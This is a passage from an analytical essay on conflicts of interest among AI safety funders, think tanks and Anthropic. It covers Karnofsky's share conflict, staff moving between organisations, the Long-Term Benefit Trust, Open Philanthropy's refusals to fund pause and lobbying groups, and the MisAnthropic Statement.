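His point about marriage is right, since nobody expects a husband to be neutral about his wife's life's work, but $20 billion makes the conflict larger. The voting argument is also weaker now, because the seven founders jointly direct a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei could presumably sell many of her ordinary shares without the founders losing control.

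So far the founders have planned to sell very little. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, which took the estimate from other outlets, reports that each meant to offer about 3.3 million shares in the listing, worth roughly $250 million. Amodei would be selling 1.4 percent of her holding.

Karnofsky wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and that readers would have to weigh it for themselves. In an earlier discussion, he had said he might decide he couldn't work on AI standards because of it. He also warned readers not to assume from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a given issue, and said he knew of more than one case in which people had got this wrong.

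He then offered two reasons to trust him anyway. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he made sure the people he dealt with knew this. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all.

The statement about a pause counts against the cruder charges. Elmore says that Open Philanthropy rejected her because it serves Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy's co-founder had said publicly that he would stop Anthropic and everyone else if he could. He risked little by saying this, though, because the decision was never going to be his. Someone can sincerely want a worldwide pause and still decide, each time a real proposal or campaign comes along, that something milder is more practical. If his interest in Anthropic affected him, it would probably be in those decisions.

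Karnofsky's claim about the share price has a similar weakness. Suppose an Anthropic share would be worth $100 with no new rules, $95 if governments required safety tests, and $40 under a pause. A shareholder who campaigns for safety tests can truthfully say he is working against his own financial interest, but he is still $55 a share better off than if he had campaigned for a pause and won. The commenter had asked about a pause, so the useful comparison was between Karnofsky's proposals and a pause, but he compared them with no new rules.

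Karnofsky's proposals in 2024 included pausing under some conditions. He wanted companies to watch for early warning signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to having protections ready or stopping development and deployment until they did. He also thought voluntary commitments weren't enough, and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. If a government had enforced all this, it might have cost Anthropic a great deal.

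In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its own version of such a framework, the responsible scaling policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which was probably the part of the policy that could have cost shareholders the most. That change alone doesn't show whether he argued for it, or why. He could have supported it for reasons unrelated to money, such as a belief that one company stopping alone would only let its rivals get ahead. But his earlier assurance that his proposals would lower the value of the shares is less convincing for a policy without that promise.

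## Do people who move between funders, think tanks and AI companies carry positions with them?

Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at the funder when he moved in November 2025. The heads of three think tanks have also served on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Elmore takes such moves as a sign of where people's loyalties lay all along. But people can change employers without changing their views, or the reverse.

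| Date | Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | Also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, until December 2023 |
| 2023 | Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruist charity | Also a trustee, until January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | Trustee, and founder of the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
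| 2024 | Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Carnegie Endowment |
| January 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Early 2025 | Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Forethought, a research group |
| Summer 2025 | Lukas Finnveden | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Also a trustee, still serving in October 2026 |
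| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Also a trustee |
| August 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Public critic of Anthropic and OpenAI |

Four of these people left the funder. Karnofsky helped run it until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He went to a think tank and then to Anthropic, while Carlsmith went straight to Anthropic. Davidson and Finnveden went to non-profits, as Carlsmith noted in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A few months after Finnveden joined Redwood, it received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood already relied on the funder, so his arrival may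 not explain the grant, but the funder's staff were now supporting a former colleague. A rate calculated from moves like these would be unreliable, because people mostly notice the ones that look suspicious.

### What would a change of position look like?

Hoping for a job can affect what someone writes. A think-tank researcher who wants to work at Anthropic in a year or two might cut a paragraph about the company's lobbying from a report without being asked. If this happened often, the writing of researchers who hoped to join Anthropic would become milder about Anthropic over time but not about OpenAI, while the writing of colleagues who wanted to stay where they were would not change. Looking only at the people Anthropic hired would be a poor test, because it would leave out those who softened their writing and never got an offer, and include those who presumably applied because they had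 always liked the company.

A move can also affect the colleagues who stay behind. They may start giving a company the benefit of the doubt when someone they trust joins it, even if that person's own views haven't changed. Any evidence of this would be in what the remaining colleagues write or which grants they recommend after the move. Their greater trust could be reasonable, since a friend inside the company may know things about it that outsiders don't.

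Nobody appears to have made either comparison for AI governance, so the argument has mostly been about individuals, and about Carlsmith in particular.

### Why Carlsmith went

Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind its AI spending, such as those about how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Anthropic hired him to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In a post on 3 November 2025, he said this might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident of it.

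He raised an objection to the job himself, which was that most of the risk of AI destroying humanity may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He answered that some of the risk comes from systems that do obey, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is blurry enough to matter.

Carlsmith also wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to try. He agreed with pause campaigners on much of this, and supported global restraint, enforced if necessary, until people understood the problem far better.

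He disagreed with the campaigners about what to do in the meantime. He wanted people to work on both restraint and safety research, since restraint mostly gives that research more time, and he thought a company could promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or backing regulation. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he admitted he was less sure than he would like to be. He didn't think it should shut down on its own now, but he could imagine a time when it should, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

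In August 2026, Elmore told Shapira why she had replied "Sellout" on Twitter. She said that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, as if going through the reasons made it all right. She couldn't stand that people congratulated him. She thought he took the job because working on Claude was the most exciting thing he could do and nobody would punish him for it. She also thought that hiring someone so well liked had reassured Anthropic's other employees that they were right to be there.

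A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with her about the post, calling it a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith should have lobbied for a treaty instead. Another commenter answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections and the replies to them differently. The critic later counted 16 readers who disagreed with his comment and 3 who agreed, but Carlsmith's post had also drawn more disagreement than agreement, by 6 to 3. On this small count, the forum's readers did not unite behind Carlsmith.

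Shapira suggested that people publish their conditions for working at Anthropic. He would feel bad about working there because the company doesn't tell the public loudly enough that somebody should stop the race. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wrote that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views, but that those views don't appear to guide the company's lobbying. If he is right, people do carry their positions into Anthropic, but those positions have little effect on what the company asks governments to do.

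### Did the job change what he said?

Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Anthropic knew that a new employee was about to say publicly that the company had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, and he still started work there. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic evidently doesn't have to play down the danger of AI. They may still feel they have to hold back from criticising the company or supporting proposals to stop it. Carlsmith's post is weaker evidence about that because he already had the job when he wrote it.

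One commenter asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Carlsmith said he had got stuck on the condition about public support, wanted to think it through, and might still sign. The commenter pointed out that several Anthropic employees had signed, so fear of his new employer doesn't explain the missing signature very well.

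Carlsmith's agreement with the company lets him write freely about AI as long as he makes clear he speaks only for himself. He needs approval for anything about his work there, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated on other AI writing he has planned. He said that if this stopped him from writing what he wanted to, he would see it as a strong reason to leave. According to his forum page, he published at least two pieces in the three months after the move, one on human-likeness in AI safety and one on building AIs that can do philosophy. Both subjects are close to his new job, but he had been writing about technical safety for years, so little can be inferred from his choice of subjects.

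In the comments, one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting Anthropic stock, since someone in his position should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said he would take the shares for now and reconsider later, because the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could donate it, and he also wanted security and perhaps children. He added that he already held stock in public companies whose value depends on AI. He therefore had a financial interest in the industry's success before he joined Anthropic, though a more diffuse one.

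Another Anthropic employee said that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He thought his social environment, his secure and prestigious job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him much more. A reader replied, correctly, that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. But if his ranking is even roughly right, a rule against owning shares would leave most of the bias in place, because people would still pick up their colleagues' outlook.

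### Think-tank heads on Anthropic's trust

Matheny and Fontaine never joined Anthropic's staff. They became trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the arrangement:

- The trust has five places. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company.
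- It owns a special class of shares that have no financial value but carry the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number rises over time to a majority of the board.
- Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions that could greatly change the company, but doesn't expect it to intervene in ordinary business.
- A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

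Critics have focused on the last provision. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything shareholders dislike.

Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so a pause wouldn't cost them money as it would Karnofsky's household. Their conflict of interest comes from having agreed to help Anthropic succeed at its mission. Anyone who thought the company should close would probably neither want the position nor get it. Researchers who work for a trustee could also censor themselves. A CNAS researcher who wanted to argue for shutting Anthropic down would be submitting the draft to an organisation whose chief executive helps pick Anthropic's directors.

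Matheny evidently took this kind of problem seriously. He resigned from the trust in December 2023, a few months after Anthropic announced the first trustees, to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Fontaine runs the think tank CNAS, which also advises on policy, and he was still a trustee in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. They can't have applied the same standard, unless RAND's work overlapped with Anthropic's interests much more than CNAS's does.

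Cuéllar's case is more awkward for the trust. He was still president of Carnegie when he became a trustee, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January. Seven months later he left the trust to lead the company's policy work and government relations. Anthropic mentioned no waiting period. The trust's rules keep trustees from profiting through shares, but evidently didn't prevent one from going directly to a senior job at the company he had been overseeing. Future trustees now know this can happen, whether or not Cuéllar had such a job in mind when he joined.

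He seems to have held his policy views before Anthropic hired him. In 2025 he co-led a study that helped inform SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that supports such rules would naturally want to hire someone who had already argued for them, which adequately explains why the job followed the study. Showing that the hope of a job influenced the study would require early drafts, or evidence that he and Anthropic were discussing a position at the time.

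### What a connection is worth

The best evidence on what people take with them when they move between institutions comes from American lobbying. Lobbyists who had worked for the federal government brought in more than half of US lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. They might earn it because they are able and know how laws get made, or because they have useful contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated these explanations by tracking what happened to the income of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress when that politician left office.

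They estimated this equation for each lobbyist $i$ in each half-year $t$:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta P_{it} + X'_{it}\theta + \gamma_{tpc} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$R_{it}$ is the logarithm of the lobbyist's revenue, and $P_{it}$ is the number of politicians the lobbyist used to work for who are still in Congress. The term $\alpha_i$ controls for the person's constant traits, including talent, and $X_{it}$ for traits that change, such as experience. $\gamma_{tpc}$ controls for changes that affect everyone connected to the same party and chamber, such as Republicans losing the Senate. $\beta$ then measures the value of having a former boss in office.

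Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied 88 lobbyists who had worked for a senator and found that they lost 24 percent of their revenue on average when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. It was large for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the powerful finance or appropriations committees, but the study couldn't detect one for those whose politician had no seat on a powerful committee. About half of the politicians who left had retired voluntarily. Their departure didn't change what their former staff knew about legislation, so clients must have been paying for access.

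The study measures revenue, so it doesn't show whether the lobbyists believed what they argued for, or whether any senator voted differently because a former assistant had called. It supports the narrower claim that a relationship formed in one job can be worth a lot of money in the next. This applies best to Cuéllar, because his job is now to manage relations with governments. It applies much less to Carlsmith, who works on Claude's behaviour. If Anthropic had hired him for his friends at Coefficient Giving, his value to the company should fall when they leave, but there is no public data that would show this.

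### People who left and turned critic

Some people leave AI companies and denounce them, which suggests that working at one does not reliably bring people round to its position. Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke of how money and peer pressure affect people inside these companies, left OpenAI in 2024 and became one of its best-known critics. Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

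Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before the six months employees must stay to own any of their shares. He so had no stake in the company's value when he spoke. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to win would do later. His resignation is therefore better evidence that an employee can come to favour a halt than that Anthropic was hiding misconduct.

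Coxon's account of his colleagues supports part of the campaigners' charge. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his remarks that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express much more fear in private. That gap is consistent with self-censorship, but Coxon attributed it to a wish to seem reasonable and did not mention grants or funders.

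Some employees also speak up without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Two months earlier, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

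These cases are no more representative than the moves into Anthropic. A resignation that draws more than 125 million views is easy to find, but someone who leaves quietly, or stays and gradually stops objecting, attracts no attention. Still, Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith describe the danger in very similar terms but disagree about whether someone who believes in it should help Anthropic build the technology.

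## Why did Open Philanthropy not fund the pause campaign?

Holly Elmore believes Open Philanthropy turned down her pause proposal in 2023 to protect Anthropic. At least three other explanations are plausible. The staff may have doubted that a pause campaign would work, the donors may have worried about their reputation or politics, or the funder may have set a high bar for advocacy of any kind. The funder would treat other groups differently under each explanation.

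| Explanation | Work the funder should refuse | Work it could still fund |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Anthropic | Anything that might seriously hurt the company, whatever the method | Proposals Anthropic could easily live with |
| Doubt that a pause campaign works | Protests and campaigns for a treaty | Other ways of getting strict rules |
| Fear for reputation and politics | Anything that might embarrass the donors, even if it has nothing to do with AI companies | Quiet work, even if it would cost Anthropic money |
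| A high bar for advocacy | Most lobbying groups, including moderate ones | Research, even if its findings alarm people |

More than one explanation can be true. A grantmaker might think protests don't work and also know that the donors would hate to pay for them.

### PauseAI US

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have given a public reason for not funding PauseAI US. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance grants, has written about refusals only in general terms. He said that people can't tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. His team often turned down work it thought was good because another funder was a better fit or because the team had other priorities that quarter.

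Elmore used to explain the refusal differently. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she told Effective Altruism Forum users that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". She might have meant that the donors feared a backlash, that the staff disliked her tactics, or that they wanted to stay on good terms with the AI companies.

Some objections are specific to PauseAI US. A private donor who reviewed 28 AI organisations put it among his top five, and a commenter replied that giving it money would do more harm than good. The commenter objected to its February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon", saying the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. The donor had read about the dispute and thought it less serious than the commenter did. A grantmaker who agreed with the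 commenter could have refused to fund the group and still wanted a pause, but the protest came too late to explain what happened in 2023.

Some professional funders do think the group is worth supporting. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness.

If Open Philanthropy's staff had admired PauseAI US and only the donors had objected, the staff could have recommended it to other donors. Muehlhauser says they regularly advise more than 20 others and have steered tens of millions of dollars from them in a single year. There is no public sign that the staff recommended PauseAI US to any of them. Such recommendations are often private, but the staff probably weren't keen on the group themselves.

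### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a better test, because it wanted strict rules without a pause and Open Philanthropy's letter refusing to fund it is public. CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers and grew to ten staff, who lobbied the US Congress. Its executive director was Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator.

CAIP wrote a model bill that would have required private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office could have blocked a release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also included liability for catastrophes, security rules for the largest data centres and emergency powers to deal with an AI system escaping human control.

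Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but he saw no way to help bring one about. Congressional staff responded to CAIP's talk of a pause with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but they invited CAIP back when it talked about audits. He also argued that the bill would make a later pause easier, because the government didn't know who owned the advanced chips and would need months to hire people who could find out.

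An office that could block the release of a Claude model would be a much bigger threat to Anthropic than a duty to publish a safety policy. So if Open Philanthropy was protecting Anthropic, we would expect it to refuse to fund CAIP. Open Philanthropy did refuse, but so did nearly all other funders.

By May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. In 2024, several donors had written it six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and a donor named JueYan Zhang. CAIP stopped most of its work that June and estimated that restarting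 would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

MIRI wants a halt to frontier AI, so it's hard to believe that it refused to fund CAIP in order to protect Anthropic. It may not have had money to give away, since it isn't mainly a grantmaker. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought CAIP was blurring the danger of extinction with ordinary problems like unreliable software, and that it might give up honesty for influence. Elmore's theory would predict almost the opposite worry. Green-Lowe sent the manager three recent articles in which CAIP wrote openly about extinction, but the manager didn't respond to them directly.

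In its letter, Open Philanthropy said its staff respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and didn't think its lobbying record was strong enough. They also had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, which are US non-profits that can lobby freely. Gifts to these groups aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't easily support them. Open Philanthropy also mentioned "heightened sensitivities" around such groups, which may be a polite reference to reputation.

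No funder would admit in a refusal letter to protecting Anthropic, so the absence of that reason means little. But people inside CAIP agreed with some of the criticism. A former employee wrote that CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. The employee had at first mainly blamed funders' attitudes to advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. Two members of the founding team left early, including the co-founder, Thomas Larsen. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought there was too little time before superintelligence.

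Green-Lowe could point to 406 meetings with congressional offices and three bills whose sponsors accepted CAIP's edits, though none of the bills passed. Everyone on his government relations staff had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. He thought donors had given far too much weight to Larsen's departure.

A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal warned other donors that when every major funder passes on a group, there is usually a reason, which funders have little incentive to publish. This is sensible advice, but the eight funders that refused CAIP did not all decide independently. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to knowing little about Washington and mostly deferring to people there. A few well-connected sceptics could therefore have cost CAIP most of its funding,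 whether they were well informed or just repeating gossip.

### Do funders prefer research to advocacy?

Green-Lowe thinks CAIP was the victim of a wider preference for research. By his estimate, US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and the big AI safety funders employ four people with academic backgrounds for every one with a background in political advocacy. His argument goes like this:

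1. Researchers have already proposed at least a dozen good policies that nobody has turned into detailed legislation.
2. Policies don't reach Congress unless somebody takes them there, so another advocate would now do more good than another researcher.
3. Grantmakers who used to be researchers find research easier to judge and may be friends with the people who do it.
4. They don't score applications against written criteria, so nothing forces them to notice this bias.

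Green-Lowe had seen a stricter system while working on grants for homelessness services. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its AI governance grants, but it weighed them "holistically", and Green-Lowe could match only about three of them to anything in CAIP's letter.

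Other applicants got equally little explanation. Apart Research, a technical safety group, complained about the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews. A senior director at the Brookings Institution negotiated for weeks over an AI safety communications project and never got a detailed reason for the refusal. So the unsatisfying answers Elmore says she got in 2023 aren't good evidence of a hidden motive.

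One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that fixed targets would tempt groups to cheat, for example by filling their calendars with unimportant meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could score the quality of the meetings too. But somebody still has to choose what earns points, and a grantmaker who trusts researchers could easily write a scoring sheet that favours them.

Funders also have a legitimate reason to be more cautious about advocacy than research. A bad research paper mostly wastes money, while bad lobbying can make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a law that is hard to repeal. Muehlhauser has said that most of his team's AI funding went to training people and producing basic knowledge because the team was so uncertain about which interventions would help.

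A former CAIP employee estimated that about 2.5 percent of AI safety money, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. This is a rough guess, with a stated range of 1 to 15 percent, because funders don't publish all their political grants. But if it's roughly right, moderate lobbyists were short of money too, as the fourth explanation predicts.

The employee found only one public Open Philanthropy recommendation for a 501(c)(4), to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Green-Lowe says this group was known for backing moderate bills, such as more funding for a federal agency to develop voluntary AI standards. Voluntary standards would place little burden on Anthropic, so the grant fits Elmore's theory. But the group had also built the biggest team in the field and hired people with a lot of policymaking experience, which would help it meet a high bar for funding. One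 grant isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A list of the other 501(c)(4) groups that applied, and what each wanted from Congress, might be.

### The grant to Palisade Research

The private donor who reviewed 28 organisations said he avoided groups that Open Philanthropy funded. He thought it seemed unwilling to fund any policy group that put extinction risk first or any group that worked against AI companies. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the funder had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research. The grantmaker had investigated Palisade and was glad to see it in the donor's top five, which also included PauseAI US, CAIP and MIRI.

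Palisade runs experiments that show AI systems doing dangerous things and uses the results to warn officials and the public. The grant to Palisade is a clear counterexample to the idea that Open Philanthropy won't pay for anything that makes people afraid of AI.

The Palisade grant is weaker evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was protecting Anthropic, because Anthropic's own leaders warn people about AI, and a frightening experiment doesn't force the company to close. The grant best fits the explanation that Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding advocacy, since Palisade mostly does research. It also fits the explanation that Open Philanthropy doubted pause campaigns, because someone can find evidence of danger useful without thinking the same of marches outside OpenAI.

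### What does Muehlhauser think of public campaigning?

Muehlhauser's view of the danger is closer to the pause campaigners' than one might expect. He wrote that since 2010 he has thought that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power, though he is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. He thinks that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", and that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk is a lack of political will.

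But he thinks public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. He attributes most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working for years, largely out of public view. His examples include government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, export controls on chips and the companies' responsible scaling policies.

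This is the best evidence for the second explanation, because the person in charge of the grants believes quiet work achieves more. It doesn't prove he applied this belief to PauseAI US. His examples also depend partly on public alarm. Green-Lowe recalls that warnings from well-known figures panicked Congress in spring 2023, but that the AI safety movement had no bill ready and no lobbyists to promote one. On that account, quiet preparation lets a movement use the opportunities that public argument creates.

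Muehlhauser would probably agree, since he says public argument may be necessary but is far from sufficient. But if political will is the scarcest thing, one would expect his team to spend a fair amount on creating it. He may have thought protest groups were a poor way to do this, or his donors may not have wanted to pay for it.

He has also written that frontier AI companies are creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that his grantees criticise them too rarely. Someone whose main aim was to protect Anthropic would have little reason to publish that. Still, it is much easier for a grantmaker to call for criticism in general than to fund a campaign that might shut down a company where his former colleagues work.

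### When the donors said no

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller fields, which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and not to enter new ones by default. According to a forum commenter, the fields it was leaving or wouldn't enter included the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore AI moral concern, so on that question the donors' preferences overrode the staff's.

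Open Philanthropy also refused to fund work to help shrimp, which would do nothing to protect Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz explained in the comments that each cause took his time and energy as well as money, especially if he wasn't convinced by it. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still preferred to help chickens, cows and pigs. He also mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". Several commenters concluded that he was worried about public relations, but he said the attacks he had meant were from effective altruists who wanted to argue about where he drew the line.

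Politics also limited what the couple would fund in AI policy. Muehlhauser's team considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent, but Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-centre advocacy. The limits were fuzzy, since Good Ventures still funded groups that regularly dealt with Republicans. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, as well as research on the moral status of AI.

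These decisions are some evidence for the third explanation, because they show the donors refusing, for their own reasons, work that the staff wanted to do. A pause campaign is public, political and likely to start arguments, so it would take much of the energy Moskovitz wanted to save. But the exits came a year after Elmore's proposal, and neither Moskovitz nor Tuna seems to have said publicly that they refused to fund a pause campaign.

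The donors' preferences can also affect what the staff believe. Oliver Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy had to stay aligned with Good Ventures and would therefore misjudge grants on subjects where Good Ventures had strong views about reputation. If he is right, a grantmaker might sincerely doubt that protests work partly because believing in them would mean arguing endlessly with the donors. The grantmaker might not know whether the doubt or the wish to avoid that argument came first.

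### Jaan Tallinn paid for both

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is a main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elmore names the fund as a backer of PauseAI US, and a forum commenter says it funds PauseAI, but neither gives an amount.

Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, probably helped fund Elmore even earlier, when she was campaigning alone. She was living on individual donations and a grant from Lightspeed Grants, a programme Habryka worked on that distributed some of Tallinn's money.

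This disproves the simplest version of the first explanation, in which anyone who owns a lot of Anthropic won't fund a pause. The comparison is imperfect because Tallinn leaves most grant decisions at the fund to other people (because of his investments, according to one commenter), while Moskovitz and Tuna sit on the boards that govern their grantmaking staff. But Tallinn set up a process that could fund Anthropic's opponents, and he kept paying when it did.

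In a discussion with a critic, he defended his investments by arguing that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest wouldn't have stopped Anthropic. Owning shares also gives him more to donate if AI succeeds, and he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly.

Suppose a donor invests $10 million in an AI company so that he can give more to safety work if AI advances quickly. In that case, the shares might be worth $1 billion just when safety work needs the money most. If a pause succeeds, he might lose the whole $10 million, but safety work would also be less urgent. He can therefore fund a pause without working against his own goals.

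The critic replied that investing in a company makes it harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn had also worried at the time that investing would look like approval, and had discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and another person. He still wasn't convinced that the world would obviously be better if he had refused. He planned to spend the proceeds on safety, but said a shortage of ready cash had limited his giving.

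Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk. That work would need less money after a successful pause. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund work on malaria and farm animals. A pause would leave just as many children with malaria, and it might lower the value of the couple's shares, leaving them less money to help. Their shares therefore give them a reason to regret a pause, and Tallinn mostly doesn't have that reason. There is no evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna ever acted on it.

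Tallinn's grants also aren't evidence of how marriages and friendships affect a funder's judgement. Until July 2023, the people who handled AI grants at Open Philanthropy worked for a man whose wife was Anthropic's president. As far as anyone has reported, the people who choose Tallinn's grants have never been in that position.

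## Do groups it funds take softer positions than groups it does not?

The groups with the largest grants seem to be quieter about Anthropic. In November 2026, about 90 people launched a public statement calling the company unsafe. None of them gave GovAI, CSET, RAND, the Horizon Institute, IAPS, FAR AI or Redwood Research as their affiliation, and Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving has supported all seven. Leaders of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and PauseAI US signed. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received about $9 million from Good Ventures a few years earlier.

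### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of trading on its reputation for safety, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the Center's more detailed charges. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's share prospectus gives this some support, since according to Mint it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. The Center also cites Anthropic's dropping of its promise to pause in February 2026, and its lobbying on AI bills in California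 and New York. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 supports the claim about California. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment.

The signatories want very different things. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". A signature is therefore good evidence that someone is willing to attack Anthropic in public, but we can infer little from it about how strictly they want governments to regulate AI. Likewise, a researcher at GovAI might want to license every large training run but not want to sign a statement about Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power".

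The website lists people with their job titles, so most of the signatures are personal. The Center is an exception, since its announcement said it had joined as an organisation. The list has since grown to more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and some staff of the seven silent groups may have signed after the launch.

### Fourteen groups compared

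Groups could also take a position on three earlier proposals: the pause letter of March 2023, SB 1047 in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

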